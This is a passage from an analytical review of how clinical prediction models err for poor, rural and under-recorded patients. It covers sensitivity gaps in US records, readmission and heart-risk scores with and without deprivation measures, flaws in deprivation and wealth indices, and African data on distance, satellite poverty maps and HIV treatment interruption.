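Barriers to care also affect a model's inputs. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) used data from All of Us, an American research programme that links volunteers' medical records to surveys. More than half of the study's 134,513 participants had delayed care or struggled to afford it in the previous year. The team counted how often participants reported an illness that was missing from their medical record.

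For 29 of 37 conditions, diagnoses that people reported were more often missing from their health records if they had delayed care or struggled to pay. The differences were modest. Among people who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with access problems and 41% of those without. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%. The rates are high in both groups partly because All of Us collects records only from participating providers. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* describes the resulting fragmentation. Patients can also misremember a diagnosis.

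Zink and colleagues then trained a model on the records of 52,046 people to predict who would receive a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years. Its sensitivity was 66.4% for people with no access problems, 58.2% for those who struggled with cost and 57.0% for those who had delayed care. The AUC did not differ significantly between the groups, so a developer who checked only the AUC would have missed the gap in sensitivity.

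When the team added participants' self-reported illnesses, sensitivity among those who struggled with cost rose to 69.4% and the gap largely closed. Adding a yes-or-no input for access problems made little difference. This contrast is good evidence that missing inputs caused part of the shortfall.

The size of the shortfall is less certain. Only 0.6% of the sample, about 310 people, developed recorded diabetes. In a group with 120 of those cases, a nine-point gap amounts to 11 patients, and the study's confidence intervals, less than two points wide, look too narrow for numbers that small. The label also depends on access to care, because the test counted people with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy and scored a model's failure to flag them as correct. These figures come from the 2024 preprint of the study, which *Nature Health* published in 2026 as *Access to care affects electronic health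 record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*.

A smaller Mayo Clinic study, which Razzano includes in his review, found a larger gap between rich and poor children. It measured each family's circumstances with the HOUSES index, which can distinguish between neighbours, unlike a postcode measure. To compute the index, researchers look up a patient's address in public property-tax records and take the home's value, floor area, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. They convert each figure to the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average, then add the four results. A home that scores −1 on value, −0.5 on floor area, 0 on bedrooms and −1 on bathrooms gets −2.5, which indicates a poorer household.

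The Mayo team tested two models that predicted which children with asthma would have a serious flare-up within a year. They compared the models' balanced error rates, which average the share of flare-ups a model misses and the share of children without one it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives 0.5. One model's rate was 0.53 for the poorest quartile and 0.39 for everyone else, a ratio of 1.35. The other model's ratio was 1.25.

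The poorest quartile of the test group contained only 15 children. Eight had a flare-up, and the model with the 1.35 ratio caught three of them. If it had caught five, the ratio would have been about 1.03. The study usefully shows how to look for a gap, but it can't establish the gap's size. An area deprivation index would not have helped, because it put only six of the test children in the most deprived group, and none had a flare-up.

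Asthma severity was missing from the files of 9 of 22 poorer children (41%) and 24 of 102 others (24%) in the training group. Razzano reports these percentages as the shares of children with missing records, but they cover only that one item. Smoking exposure was missing for 73% of the poorer children and 38% of the others, while missing check-up visits were about equally common in both groups. The model with the 1.35 ratio did not use severity as an input, so the gaps in severity data can't have directly caused its errors. They suggest that poorer children's files were less complete in general, which the Mayo team offers as a possible explanation for the errors.

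In earlier work by the same group, diagnosis codes identified only 31% of the children who met clinical criteria for asthma, while software that read the doctors' notes identified 81%.

### Whose illness southern African records contain

Naidoo and Naidoo (2026), in *Algorithmic governance in artificial intelligence-driven health systems*, argue that southern African health data under-represent rural people, women and people on low incomes. Algorithms use those data to classify patients, and the classifications help determine who gets care. They draw on Michel Foucault's idea of "biopolitics", the way modern states govern populations by measuring and regulating them. They argue that the data also set a standard of normal health that can marginalise rural people and those with rare conditions.

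Their most concrete example is genetic tracking of outbreaks. Software that tracks the spread of a virus or bacterium depends on sequencing machines, stable internet and trained analysts, which are concentrated in major hospitals and national institutes. Laboratories therefore sequence rural outbreaks of HIV or tuberculosis late or not at all, and health services respond slowly.

The argument is largely conceptual, and Rennie Naidoo calls the work a "conceptual framework" in a popular account, Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes*. The paper is a commentary with no data of its own. Its account of the COVID-19 pandemic is hedged, saying that people without internet access "would have faced" difficulties and that prediction tools "may have used" data that under-reported rural areas. For its claim about underdiagnosis in marginalised communities, it cites guiding principles on racial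 and ethnic disparities by the Chicago physician Marshall Chin and colleagues. These are weak support for a claim about southern Africa. The measurements behind its point about genetic risk scores are firmer.

That article also links to Saidi, Nenad and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging digital health gaps in South Africa*, for evidence of incomplete medical histories. They interviewed ten digital health experts and three doctors, who described provinces that buy incompatible systems and public hospitals that lack equipment and staff. One participant knew of no large-scale digital services in the public sector. These interviews can explain why patients' histories get split, but not how often it happens. Fox and colleagues and Murphy and colleagues measured this for HIV using a national laboratory database, which shows that the public sector does hold some linked data. Most other records are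 harder to use. *Completeness of Paper-Based Clinical Records as a Dimension of Clinical Record Quality*, a study of South African public hospitals, cites research from sub-Saharan Africa in which 30% to 70% of clinical records were incomplete.

None of the African studies of distance and split histories tested a prediction model, and the two studies that linked thin records to model errors were American. The claim that a model would misjudge need in rural southern Africa is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, because the two-village error requires only that distance keeps some sick people from getting a diagnosis. Testing the claim would mean examining people at home, whether or not they had ever attended a clinic, and comparing the results with the model's predictions.

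By December 2024, a South African programme had screened more than 450,000 people for tuberculosis using 33 mobile clinics and software that reads chest X-rays. Mobile clinics like these can find undiagnosed patients in distant villages, as long as planners don't use clinic records to choose the routes.

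## Would it be fairer to leave sociomarkers out?

The Chicago hospital's plan went wrong after its data team added ZIP codes, so the obvious remedy is to remove such inputs. A model that does not use addresses can't directly move a patient down the list because of where they live. Patients may also object if two people with the same blood pressure and cholesterol get different advice because one of them lives in a poorer district. In Britain, people call treatment that varies by address "postcode prescribing", usually as a complaint. It is hard to say how many patients object. Xia, An and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health*, pooled four large American studies and found that about 20% of participants were missing some social information, possibly because they did not want to give it.

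The case for keeping sociomarkers is that people in poor or remote places face higher risks. A model that ignores this gives poor and rich patients with the same test results the same risk estimate, which may be too low for the poor patients. Kimenai and Shah argue that leaving deprivation out of heart-risk scores may widen existing inequalities. Removing sociomarkers may also reduce inequity less than expected, because other inputs carry much of the same information. Dropping ZIP codes and similar inputs from the appointment scheduler, for example, shortened the extra wait for Black patients but did not end it.

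### Readmission scores that never used income

If removing sociomarkers were enough to end the gap between rich and poor, models without them would make the same errors for both. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to check this. It applied three common scores to 10.6 million adult hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019. The scores predict which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days, so that staff can give them more help with going home.

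None of the three models uses income or neighbourhood. LACE uses the length of the stay, whether the admission was an emergency, the patient's other illnesses and recent emergency visits. The HOSPITAL score includes blood results, the type of admission and previous admissions, though the researchers had to drop two blood tests that their data lacked. The third model comes from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, and uses age and more than 100 variables for medical conditions. The team ran it with its published weights, then again with weights re-estimated from half of the local data.

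They compared patients from the poorest quarter of ZIP codes, by median income, with everyone else. Below, "missed" is the share of readmitted patients whom the score had rated low-risk, and "wrongly flagged" is the share of patients not readmitted whom it had rated high-risk.

| Score and state | Missed, low-income | Missed, others | Wrongly flagged, low-income | Wrongly flagged, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
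| LACE, Maryland | 65% | 71% | 15% | 11% |
| LACE, Florida | 64% | 70% | 16% | 12% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 69% | 75% | 12% | 10% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 64% | 71% | 14% | 11% |
| CMS, published weights, Maryland | 26% | 32% | 51% | 45% |
| CMS, published weights, Florida | 38% | 44% | 40% | 35% |
| CMS, local weights, Maryland | 27% | 30% | 35% | 31% |
| CMS, local weights, Florida | 35% | 40% | 34% | 31% |

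In every row, the scores wrongly flagged low-income patients more often than higher-income patients, and missed higher-income patients more often. The gaps range from two to seven percentage points. Only one, the three-point gap in misses for the locally weighted CMS model in Maryland, could easily be due to chance. Local weights roughly halved both gaps in Maryland but did not close them.

These scores left income out but still reflected it. Low-income patients in Maryland stayed in hospital longer (5.2 days on average, against 4.7) and had more chronic illness, and LACE gives points for both.

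The percentages also don't show how many people each error affects. In Maryland, 12.7% of low-income patients were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 10.6% of the others. Out of every 1,000 low-income discharges, LACE would miss about 83 readmissions and wrongly flag about 131 people. Out of every 1,000 other discharges, it would miss about 75 and wrongly flag about 98. LACE therefore misses a smaller share of readmissions among low-income patients, but more readmissions per 1,000 discharges.

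Gaps like these can appear even when every predicted risk is correct. In this invented example, a hospital flags everyone with a 30% risk and nobody with a 5% risk, and both figures are correct for both groups.

| | Higher-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 5% risk | 800 | 600 |
| Patients with a 30% risk, all flagged | 200 | 400 |
| Patients readmitted | 100 | 150 |
| Readmitted but not flagged | 40 (40%) | 30 (20%) |
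| Flagged but not readmitted | 140 of 900 (16%) | 280 of 850 (33%) |

The low-income group has more wrong flags and fewer misses only because more of its members are at high risk. Adding income to a model would not necessarily shrink this gap. If low income raises the risk of readmission beyond what the clinical inputs capture, including it would push more low-income patients over the threshold. The hospital would then catch more of their readmissions but also wrongly flag more low-income patients.

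Wang and colleagues give another reason why the gaps may be misleading. Some low-income patients counted as wrongly flagged may have needed to return to hospital but put it off, or gone to a hospital in another state, which the data do not cover. Some better-off patients may have returned when their risk was not high, because richer groups tend to use more care. A hospital that equalised the error rates by flagging fewer low-income patients would take help away from the sicker group.

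### Heart-risk scores with and without deprivation

The readmission study didn't test a score that includes income, so it can't show what including it would change. A Scottish comparison of heart-risk scores comes closer to showing this. Kimenai, Pirondini and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic Deprivation*, followed 15,506 people and compared their predicted ten-year risks with what happened to them. The scores were the European SCORE2, the American Pooled Cohort Equations and the Scottish ASSIGN, which includes deprivation.

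| Score | Most deprived: predicted | Most deprived: observed | Least deprived: predicted | Least deprived: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE2 | 4.63% | 6.43% | 4.72% | 3.97% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 4.66% | 6.69% | 4.85% | 4.22% |
| ASSIGN | 8.39% | 9.13% | 6.45% | 6.21% |

ASSIGN's figures are higher because it counts a wider range of heart conditions. In the most deprived group, the ratio of expected to observed cases (E/O) was 0.72 for SCORE2, 0.70 for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 0.92 for ASSIGN. SCORE2 would predict 46 cases per 1,000 people in that group, but 64 would occur.

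SCORE2 gave the most and least deprived groups almost the same average risk, although 30.1% of the most deprived smoked, compared with 8.5% of the least deprived, and twice as many had diabetes. The most deprived were younger on average, which probably offset their higher rates of smoking and diabetes. The usual medical risk factors therefore did not make up for the missing information about deprivation.

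The comparison has weaknesses. ASSIGN differs from the other scores in more than deprivation, so the table can't isolate the effect of deprivation. Kimenai and colleagues came closer by refitting all three scores to the Scottish data with deprivation as an added input. This clearly improved prediction for men, but for women the result was compatible with no effect. People from less deprived areas were also more likely to join the study, which may have made the differences look smaller than they are, and nearly all the participants were white.

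Including deprivation does not keep a score up to date, either. The figures above come from scores the team had already reset to the average risk in the whole sample. Before that, ASSIGN predicted about twice the observed risk because its developers had used data from the 1980s, when heart disease was more common. Resetting the average can't fix SCORE2's error, because raising predictions for the poorest group raises them for the richest too.

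### PREVENT: a neighbourhood index as an option

The American Heart Association has made a deprivation index an optional part of its newer PREVENT equations, which estimate the risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure in adults aged 30 to 79. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, built them from the records of 3,281,919 people. Unlike the Pooled Cohort Equations, they do not use race. Instead, a doctor can enter the patient's ZIP code, and the calculator adds the Social Deprivation Index for that area. The index combines seven local measures, which *Social Determinants of Health and Clinical Outcomes in Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* lists as poverty, short schooling, single-parent households, rented homes, overcrowding, households without a car, and adults under 65 without work.

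Britain had taken this step in 2007 with the first QRISK score. Australian experts also considered measures of ethnicity and deprivation as one of eight criteria when choosing a national equation, according to *Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia*.

In PREVENT, the index has a small effect on most people's scores. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, calculated scores for imaginary 50-year-olds with average health. Moving from the least deprived tenth of areas to the most deprived raised a woman's ten-year risk from 1.6% to 2.0% and a man's from 2.5% to 3.3%. Changing the woman's blood pressure across its full range moved her risk from 1.4% to 8.2%.

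American guidelines use 7.5% as the threshold for starting some blood pressure treatment, so the index doesn't change the recommendation for either of these people, but it matters for patients near the threshold. If the same proportional rise held at higher risks, a man with a 6% risk in the least deprived areas would have a risk of about 7.9% in the most deprived, and the guideline would favour medication.

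In *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025) scored 50,123 primary care patients using records from Vanderbilt University's medical center in Nashville. The index was available for 99.6% of them. PREVENT predicts much lower risks than the Pooled Cohort Equations. Among patients not already taking statins, the number who qualified at the 7.5% threshold fell by 78.2%, and by 81.2% among Black patients.

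The neighbourhood index offset part of this difference, but only by lowering the scores of non-Black patients. That does little for a Black patient who has just fallen below the threshold. Even with the threshold lowered to 3%, 32.7% more white patients would qualify than under the old equations, while 4.7% fewer Black patients would. The old equations overestimated risk, so some of the lost prescriptions may have been unnecessary. Still, dropping one sensitive variable and adding a neighbourhood index affected Black and white patients differently.

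The index also doesn't help patients who have no score. A clinic may have a patient's ZIP code but lack the cholesterol and kidney results that PREVENT needs. Harris, Bilker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The coverage gap in PREVENT* that these results are most often missing for poorer patients. In one large academic health system, 52% of cholesterol values were missing. When researchers there estimated the missing values to score everyone, calibration was worst for patients on Medicaid and those from the most deprived areas.

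### How much do social variables change accuracy and error?

The most direct evidence comes from a study by Xia and colleagues, who added education, income and employment to a clinical model, the Pooled Cohort Equations, and measured the change in each group. They first added area-level measures, then both area-level and individual ones. The study covered 26,316 American adults, 2,673 of whom later had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease.

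Area-level measures alone did not improve the model's ranking of patients. Adding both area-level and individual measures raised the C-statistic for Black participants by 0.0051, or about five more correctly ranked pairs in every thousand. On a 0% to 100% scale of how close predictions came to outcomes, the gains were 0.40 points for Black participants, 0.27 for white participants, 0.43 for women and 0.11 for men. These gains are real but tiny. Adding individual measures to a version of PREVENT that already had an area deprivation index did not improve ranking, and the gains on the other scale were even smaller.

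As in the Durham study, this is partly because the medical record already captures much of the social information. People on low incomes had a 35% higher rate of heart attack and stroke than others of the same age and sex, but the difference shrank once the model included blood pressure, smoking, diabetes and similar factors.

A larger study found that social variables made even less difference. In *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) retrained PREVENT on the records of 554,675 American adults, with and without these variables. Accuracy and calibration barely changed in any subgroup, and the small changes went in both directions. Wang and colleagues conclude that PREVENT is fair across social groups, but some of their figures are less reassuring. Among people at the 25th percentile of predicted risk, 1.5%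 of those with public insurance had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 0.7% of those with private insurance. The study is a conference abstract, so it gives little detail about why these rates differ.

Results differ for other diseases. MDedge's *Adding social determinants of health to AI models boosts HF risk prediction* reports that ZIP-code measures of income, schooling and unemployment improved a model's predictions of death among Black patients in hospital with heart failure, but not among other patients. *Exploring the variation in associations between socioeconomic indicators and non-communicable diseases* (Svalestuen, Sari and colleagues, 2024) used a Norwegian survey of 21,083 adults and found that household income helped identify people who had had diabetes or a stroke, but not those who had had a heart attack.

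Developers can also keep social variables and correct the model for unequal errors. Razzano describes a 2024 score that predicts hospital admission among 10,192 diabetes patients in Florida from their social circumstances. Adjusting the score for fairness reduced its bias with little loss of accuracy.

These small gains are a fair argument for removal, because a service that worries about misuse gives up little by dropping a sociomarker that adds almost nothing to accuracy. But the Scottish results show a large error in the 12% of people living in the most deprived areas. The American studies also looked at subgroups and found little, perhaps because the measures differ. The Scottish index covers seven domains, including health itself, while an American ZIP code can contain tens of thousands of people, rich and poor.

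### When inclusion helps

The label may also help explain the small American effect. Harris and colleagues note that more than 90% of the people used to build PREVENT came from one commercial database of bills and medical records, which may under-record heart attacks and strokes among disadvantaged patients. Suppose the true rate is 10% in rich areas and 14% in poor ones, but the records capture 90% of cases in rich areas and 75% in poor ones. The developers will see rates of 9% and 10.5%, and the model will learn that living in a poor area raises risk by 17% instead of 40%. With worse records, as in the two villages, the same input would lower a poor patient's score. A sociomarker can correct an underestimate only if the label counts poor people's illnesses about as completely as everyone else's.

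A higher score also has to lead to something the patient wants. Heart-risk scores do, because they prompt a conversation about treatment that the patient can decline. The Chicago plan did not, because patients from ZIP codes linked to longer stays would have missed out on a case manager. A clinic that uses one no-show score both to offer lifts and to double-book would need to decide separately for each use whether to include neighbourhood in the score.

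Even when the label is sound and the score is used to offer help, including sociomarkers lowers some people's scores. To lower the right people's scores, the measure has to be accurate for each person. Xia and colleagues checked whether individual and area-level measures identified the same people as disadvantaged, using kappa, which is 0 when two measures agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.21 for income, 0.18 for education and 0.01 for unemployment. A poor woman in a rich ZIP code may therefore get a lower PREVENT score with the index than without it.

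Area-level measures can still be useful. *Socioeconomic Deprivation and the Incidence of 12 Cardiovascular Diseases* summarises earlier research which found that people in deprived areas have more heart disease, even after allowing for their own occupation, education or income. An area measure can therefore record something real about a place even if it is a poor guide to one resident's income. Where a clinic can ask patients about money and schooling, and they are willing to answer, using both kinds of measure is safer than using the postcode alone.

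Some places have no suitable measure. *The Role of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Model Selection in Primary Prevention* tested nine heart-risk scores on Lithuanian patients, but had to leave out the deprivation index in the Scottish score and the postcode in the Australian one because neither applied in Lithuania.

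## Do measures of poverty, neighbourhood and distance mean the same thing in African settings?

Unlike the Lithuanian researchers, developers in Africa can often find a substitute for a foreign deprivation index, such as an asset score from a household survey, the district a patient gives at registration or a poverty map made from satellite images. A model can technically use any of these in place of a Townsend score or a ZIP code, but each rests on its own assumptions, and "poor" or "far away" can mean something different in Maputo, rural Nigeria and Manchester.

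### House prices in the American index

Even the American measures are less reliable than their wide use suggests. The Area Deprivation Index, which did well in the comparison by Limburg and colleagues, combines 17 census measures, including poverty, schooling, crowding, income and home values, into a weighted sum for each neighbourhood. Most researchers use a version called the Neighborhood Atlas, which ranks areas of 600 to 3,000 people. Medicare also uses it to decide which groups of doctors and hospitals get larger advance payments.

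The weights are meant for measures on a common scale, such as the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Petterson (2023) showed in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index* that the Atlas applies them to raw figures. In one of his illustrations, 41% of residents have incomes below 1.5 times the poverty line, which adds 0.04 to the score (0.1037 × 0.41), while a median home value of $96,800 subtracts 6,660 (−0.0688 × 96,800). Home value and income together make up about 99% of the total, and the other 15 measures make up about 1%.

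Poor tenants in an expensive city therefore look well off. The census takes home values only from owners who live in their homes, so a few costly houses can determine the figure for a neighbourhood of renters. No neighbourhood in Washington, DC, reaches the Atlas's 85th percentile, the cut-off for Medicare's payments. With the measures on a common scale, 85 of the city's 532 neighbourhoods (16%) reach it, while the share of Ohio neighbourhoods that do so falls from 28.7% to 18.3%. *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* found the same pattern when it compared the index with one that leaves out housing costs.

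The Atlas team told critics that nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed studies support the index. Petterson answers that almost any measure of deprivation would correlate with health. Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026), in *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, built a corrected index with newer data. It differed from the Atlas by at least 20 points out of 100 in 26.2% of neighbourhoods. It explained life expectancy better only in those neighbourhoods, by about six percentage points. The error therefore has little effect in most places, though it matters a great deal in some cities.

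### How a survey turns a radio and a floor into a wealth score

House prices would be a poor basis for an index in much of rural Africa. *Measuring wealth in rural communities* points out that the value of land and housing can be hard to determine there. Income is also difficult to measure in a short interview. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a large American-funded series of national household surveys, use possessions instead. Rutstein (2008), in *The DHS Wealth Index*, describes the method:

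1. Interviewers record what the household owns, what its floor, roof and walls are made of, where it gets water and what kind of toilet it has.
2. Analysts turn each answer into yes-or-no items, so that "earth floor" and "cement floor" become separate items.
3. A technique called principal component analysis finds the weights that spread households out as widely as possible. Items that tend to occur together get large weights.
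4. The weighted total is the household's score, which analysts rescale so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
5. Analysts rank the population by score and divide it into fifths, from poorest to richest.

The example below uses four of the 60 weights that Martel, Mbofana and Cousens (2021) calculated from a 2008 survey in Mozambique, in *The polychoric dual-component wealth index as an alternative to the DHS index*. The ownership rates are invented. If 20% of households have electricity, the standard deviation of that item is 0.4, so a household with electricity is (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 2 standard deviations above average. The weight for electricity is 0.273, so the household gains 2 × 0.273 = 0.546 on its wealth score.

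| Item | Weight | Households with it | Town household | Farm household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.273 | 20% | yes: +0.546 | no: −0.137 |
| Radio | 0.097 | 50% | no: −0.097 | yes: +0.097 |
| Earth floor | −0.174 | 80% | no: +0.348 | yes: −0.087 |
| Bicycle | −0.058 | 50% | no: +0.058 | yes: −0.058 |
| Score before rescaling | | | 0.855 | −0.185 |

If the farm household sold its bicycle, its score would rise to −0.069. This absurd result occurs because the analysis has no definition of wealth. It finds whatever pattern the items share, and in Mozambique that pattern is partly the difference between town and country. Electricity, televisions and cement walls are concentrated in towns, but bicycles are not.

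Rutstein notes that the surveys first asked about floors, toilets and water because of their link with diarrhoea. A model that predicts childhood illness from the wealth index is therefore using sanitation as well as poverty, and it can't separate their effects.

### Rich in Benin, poor in Vietnam

Because every survey calculates its own weights and sets its own average to 0, the scores are relative to one country in one year. A family can drop into a lower fifth because its neighbours have bought televisions. Rutstein and Staveteig (2014), in *Making the Demographic and Health Surveys Wealth Index Comparable*, tried to convert between surveys. They chose eight markers of living standards, such as owning a refrigerator or lacking several basic needs, found where each fell on the two countries' scales and fitted a straight line. For Benin in 2006 and Vietnam in 2002, the line was:

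score on Vietnam's scale = −0.67 + 0.81 × score in Benin

A household that scored 0 on Benin's scale was in the second-richest fifth there, but it scores −0.67 on Vietnam's scale, which puts it in the second-poorest fifth. By Vietnam's cut-offs, 53.7% of Benin's people were in the poorest fifth. African countries also differ widely from one another. On Vietnam's scale, Gabon's average was 0.51 in 2012 and Ethiopia's was −1.28 in 2011. If a hospital in Ethiopia uses a model trained in Gabon with "poorest fifth" as an input, that label will describe much poorer people than it did in Gabon.

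Global Data Lab's *About the wealth indicators* recommends the International Wealth Index, which scores every household on one fixed scale. A common index loses detail, however. Rutstein and Staveteig point out that only a small set of possessions appears in nearly every survey, so the index has to ignore the rest.

### How much poorer is the countryside?

In the Mozambican survey, the index placed 95.8% of the people of Maputo, the capital, in the richest fifth and none in the poorest three-fifths. Martel and colleagues treat this as a sign of urban bias, because large cities in poor countries have many poor residents. The weights for goats, sheep, pigs and chickens were all slightly below zero, so owning livestock barely affected the score, which is a serious fault in a measure of farmers' wealth.

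Rutstein accepts that the index does not easily separate the poorest rural families from other poor ones. Owning chickens may indicate wealth in a village but poverty in a city, so the surveys later calculated separate urban and rural indexes and combined them. But he also argues that most people in slums are better off than most people in the countryside, and that this is largely why people move to cities. If he is right, some of Maputo's lead reflects a real difference in wealth.

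Martel and colleagues found that the bias persisted after the change. Their alternative ranks materials from cheap to expensive and adds a second pattern from the data, which captures livestock, carts and bicycles. Its results were closer to a ranking by household spending, which is better evidence than their intuition about Maputo.

### How far is the clinic?

Developers use distance to represent the difficulty of reaching care, but patients who live equally far from a clinic can have very different journeys. For example, two invented patients each live 6 km from a clinic in a straight line. One has a 15-minute minibus ride on a paved road. The other walks 9 km around a river, which takes two hours, or 14 km in the rainy season, when the path floods. Straight-line distance misses this difference. Estimated travel time captures it, but only if the estimate assumes the right transport and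 season.

The cost of travel also affects what these measures mean. The taxi fare that Fredriksson and colleagues used in Zanzibar should reflect long journeys and bad roads, but the same fare is harder for a poorer family to pay. In the Tanzanian data of Manongi and colleagues, admissions fell sharply beyond a three-hour journey, but that threshold would be a poor guide in a city where the obstacle is the fare.

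Most distance measures also assume that people go to the nearest clinic. Patients may travel further to reach a clinic with drugs in stock, or to avoid meeting neighbours at an HIV clinic. If two areas each have 10,000 people and 1,000 malaria cases, and 300 of the first area's patients use the second area's clinic, the rates calculated from clinic records will be 7% and 13%, although the true rate in both areas is 10%.

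Measuring distance requires knowing where the patient lives. The HOUSES index and the neighbourhood option in PREVENT start from a street address or ZIP code. In a settlement without formal addresses, a clerk may record a village, a landmark or a local government area instead. Nigeria's 774 local government areas average more than a quarter of a million people each, so a clinic's nearest and most distant patients can have the same recorded location.

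The national Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) record map coordinates, but the programme deliberately shifts them by up to 2 km in towns and 5 km in the countryside before release. A village 3 km from a clinic can therefore appear to be 8 km away.

### Poverty maps from space

Satellites photograph every village, whether or not it has addresses or a recent survey. To make a poverty map, researchers convert the images into numbers, train a model to predict wealth in surveyed places, and apply it elsewhere. Programmes in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of Congo have used such maps to target social assistance.

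Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested the method in ten countries, including Nigeria and Kenya. They trained a model on three-quarters of the surveyed places in each country, tested it on the rest and repeated this 100 times. They measured how well the predicted ranking matched the survey's on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

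| Places compared | Match between predicted and surveyed ranking |
|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.71 to 0.83 |
| Urban areas only | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Rural areas only | 0.40 to 0.82 |

The national figures are higher partly because satellite images clearly show which places are towns, and towns are usually richer. In Nigeria and Kenya, the maps were worse at ranking urban areas by wealth than rural ones, so a planner would have most trouble telling a poor urban neighbourhood from a richer one.

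The errors also differed between countries, with the Nigerian maps ranking rural areas as poorer than the surveys did and the Kenyan maps ranking them as richer. A programme that sent mobile clinics to the places with the lowest predicted wealth would therefore send too many to rural Nigeria and too few to rural Kenya. Adjusting urban and rural predictions separately reduced the errors in some countries, but it requires reliable information on which places are urban.

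For Nigeria and Kenya, Aiken and colleagues used the DHS wealth index as the ground truth. *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* trained its maps on a similar asset index from 43 surveys in 23 African countries. If an asset index overstates the wealth of towns, a map trained on it will too, and testing the map against the same index won't reveal the error.

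### What does a place predict in Nigeria?

Nigerian HIV programmes use place more crudely, as a name in a record. Ijaiya, Troncoso and colleagues (2025), in *Use of machine learning in predicting continuity of HIV treatment*, built a model from the records of 41,394 people at 101 health facilities in four states. Like the model by Ogbechie and colleagues, it predicted treatment interruptions of more than 28 days. The best version, which combined many small decision trees, had a sensitivity of 69.2%, a specificity of 82.3% and an AUC of 0.843. About two-thirds of the interruptions it predicted occurred. Among children under ten, sensitivity was only 52.9%.

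Patients' past lateness and visit history were important inputs. The patient's state, the patient's local government area and the facility's state were also among the top 20. The team measured importance by shuffling one input at a time and recording how much worse the predictions became. A patient's state and the facility's state will usually be the same, so when one is shuffled the model can still use the other. The method can therefore understate how much the model depends on place.

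The state figures suggest how much place could contribute:

| State | Share of patients | Interruption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Akwa Ibom | 52.9% | 38.7% |
| Niger | 16.9% | 42.4% |
| Adamawa | 15.5% | 17.1% |
| Cross River | 14.7% | 17.7% |

If these rates apply per patient, ranking people by state alone would give an AUC of about 0.61, well below the model's 0.843 but above the 0.58 of Epic's no-show model in Texas.

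The meaning of "Niger State" is less clear. Patients there may be poorer or live farther from care, clinics may have shorter opening hours or fewer staff, or the records may be worse. If 20% of patients truly interrupt treatment in each of two states, but clinics in one state fail to record a quarter of the refills that patients collect, the recorded rate there will be 40% (20% plus a quarter of the other 80%). A model trained on these records will associate living in that state with double the risk, and half of the patients recorded as interrupting treatment will have collected their drugs.

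Ijaiya and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities. They list staffing, privacy and poor record-keeping among the influences on interruption, and mention unrecorded moves between clinics, like those in Johannesburg. The remedy depends on the explanation, since a patient who can't afford the journey may need transport money, while a clinic that loses refill records needs a better clerk or computer. Phoning or visiting a random sample of supposed defaulters in each state would help to tell these explanations apart.

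The test could not do so, because the team divided the data by patient. People from the same 101 facilities were in both the training and test groups, so the model could use what it had learned about each facility's habits, including how it kept records. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would work at a facility outside the programme.

Urban or rural residence also means different things in different countries. Ijaiya and colleagues cite a study in the Democratic Republic of Congo in which urban patients were more likely to interrupt treatment, and a review of Ethiopian research in which rural patients were more likely to do so.

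### Clinics that drop out of the data in Malawi

Poor record-keeping can also remove a place from a model altogether. Metz, Haggard and colleagues (2025), in *Application and Validation of Geospatial Foundation Model Data*, tried to predict 15 health and population measures for 552 clinic catchment areas in Malawi. They used satellite data, mobile phone records, and Google's data on searches, maps, weather and air quality. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and several of the researchers work for Google.

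The team dropped facilities that had missed more than 23 of 29 monthly reports or more than 7 of 10 quarterly ones. They also dropped facilities with zeros in at least 75% of their reports, assuming that most such zeros were gaps in reporting. That left 463 catchments with usable data on antenatal visits, 450 on malaria, 327 on tuberculosis and 227 on child malnutrition.

A clinic would fail the test for zeros if it is small and sees no malnourished children in most months, or if nobody there is trained to recognise them. Suppose 60 clinics near towns report regularly and see 5 malnourished children per 1,000, while 40 remote clinics seldom report and would find 15 per 1,000. A model trained on the first 60 will probably predict too few cases around the other 40. As with the two villages, testing the model on recorded cases will not reveal the error. Metz and colleagues warn that excluding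 facilities may have biased their results if those facilities differed from the rest.

Their results were mixed even among the facilities they kept. On catchments held back for testing, the combined model explained 68% of the variation in new HIV cases and 55% in child vaccinations. Both are counts, which partly reflect the number of people in each catchment. In cross-validation, which tests a model repeatedly on parts of its training data, it explained 57% of the variation in HIV cases but only 38% in the share of HIV tests that were positive and 4% in the tuberculosis rate. For the share of HIV patients whose treatment was not controlled, estimating from neighbouring catchments worked better than any of the new data sources.

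Search data may add another bias. Metz and colleagues cite a figure showing that only about 15% of Malawians used the internet, so searches best describe the minority who were online.

### Which groups should a developer compare?

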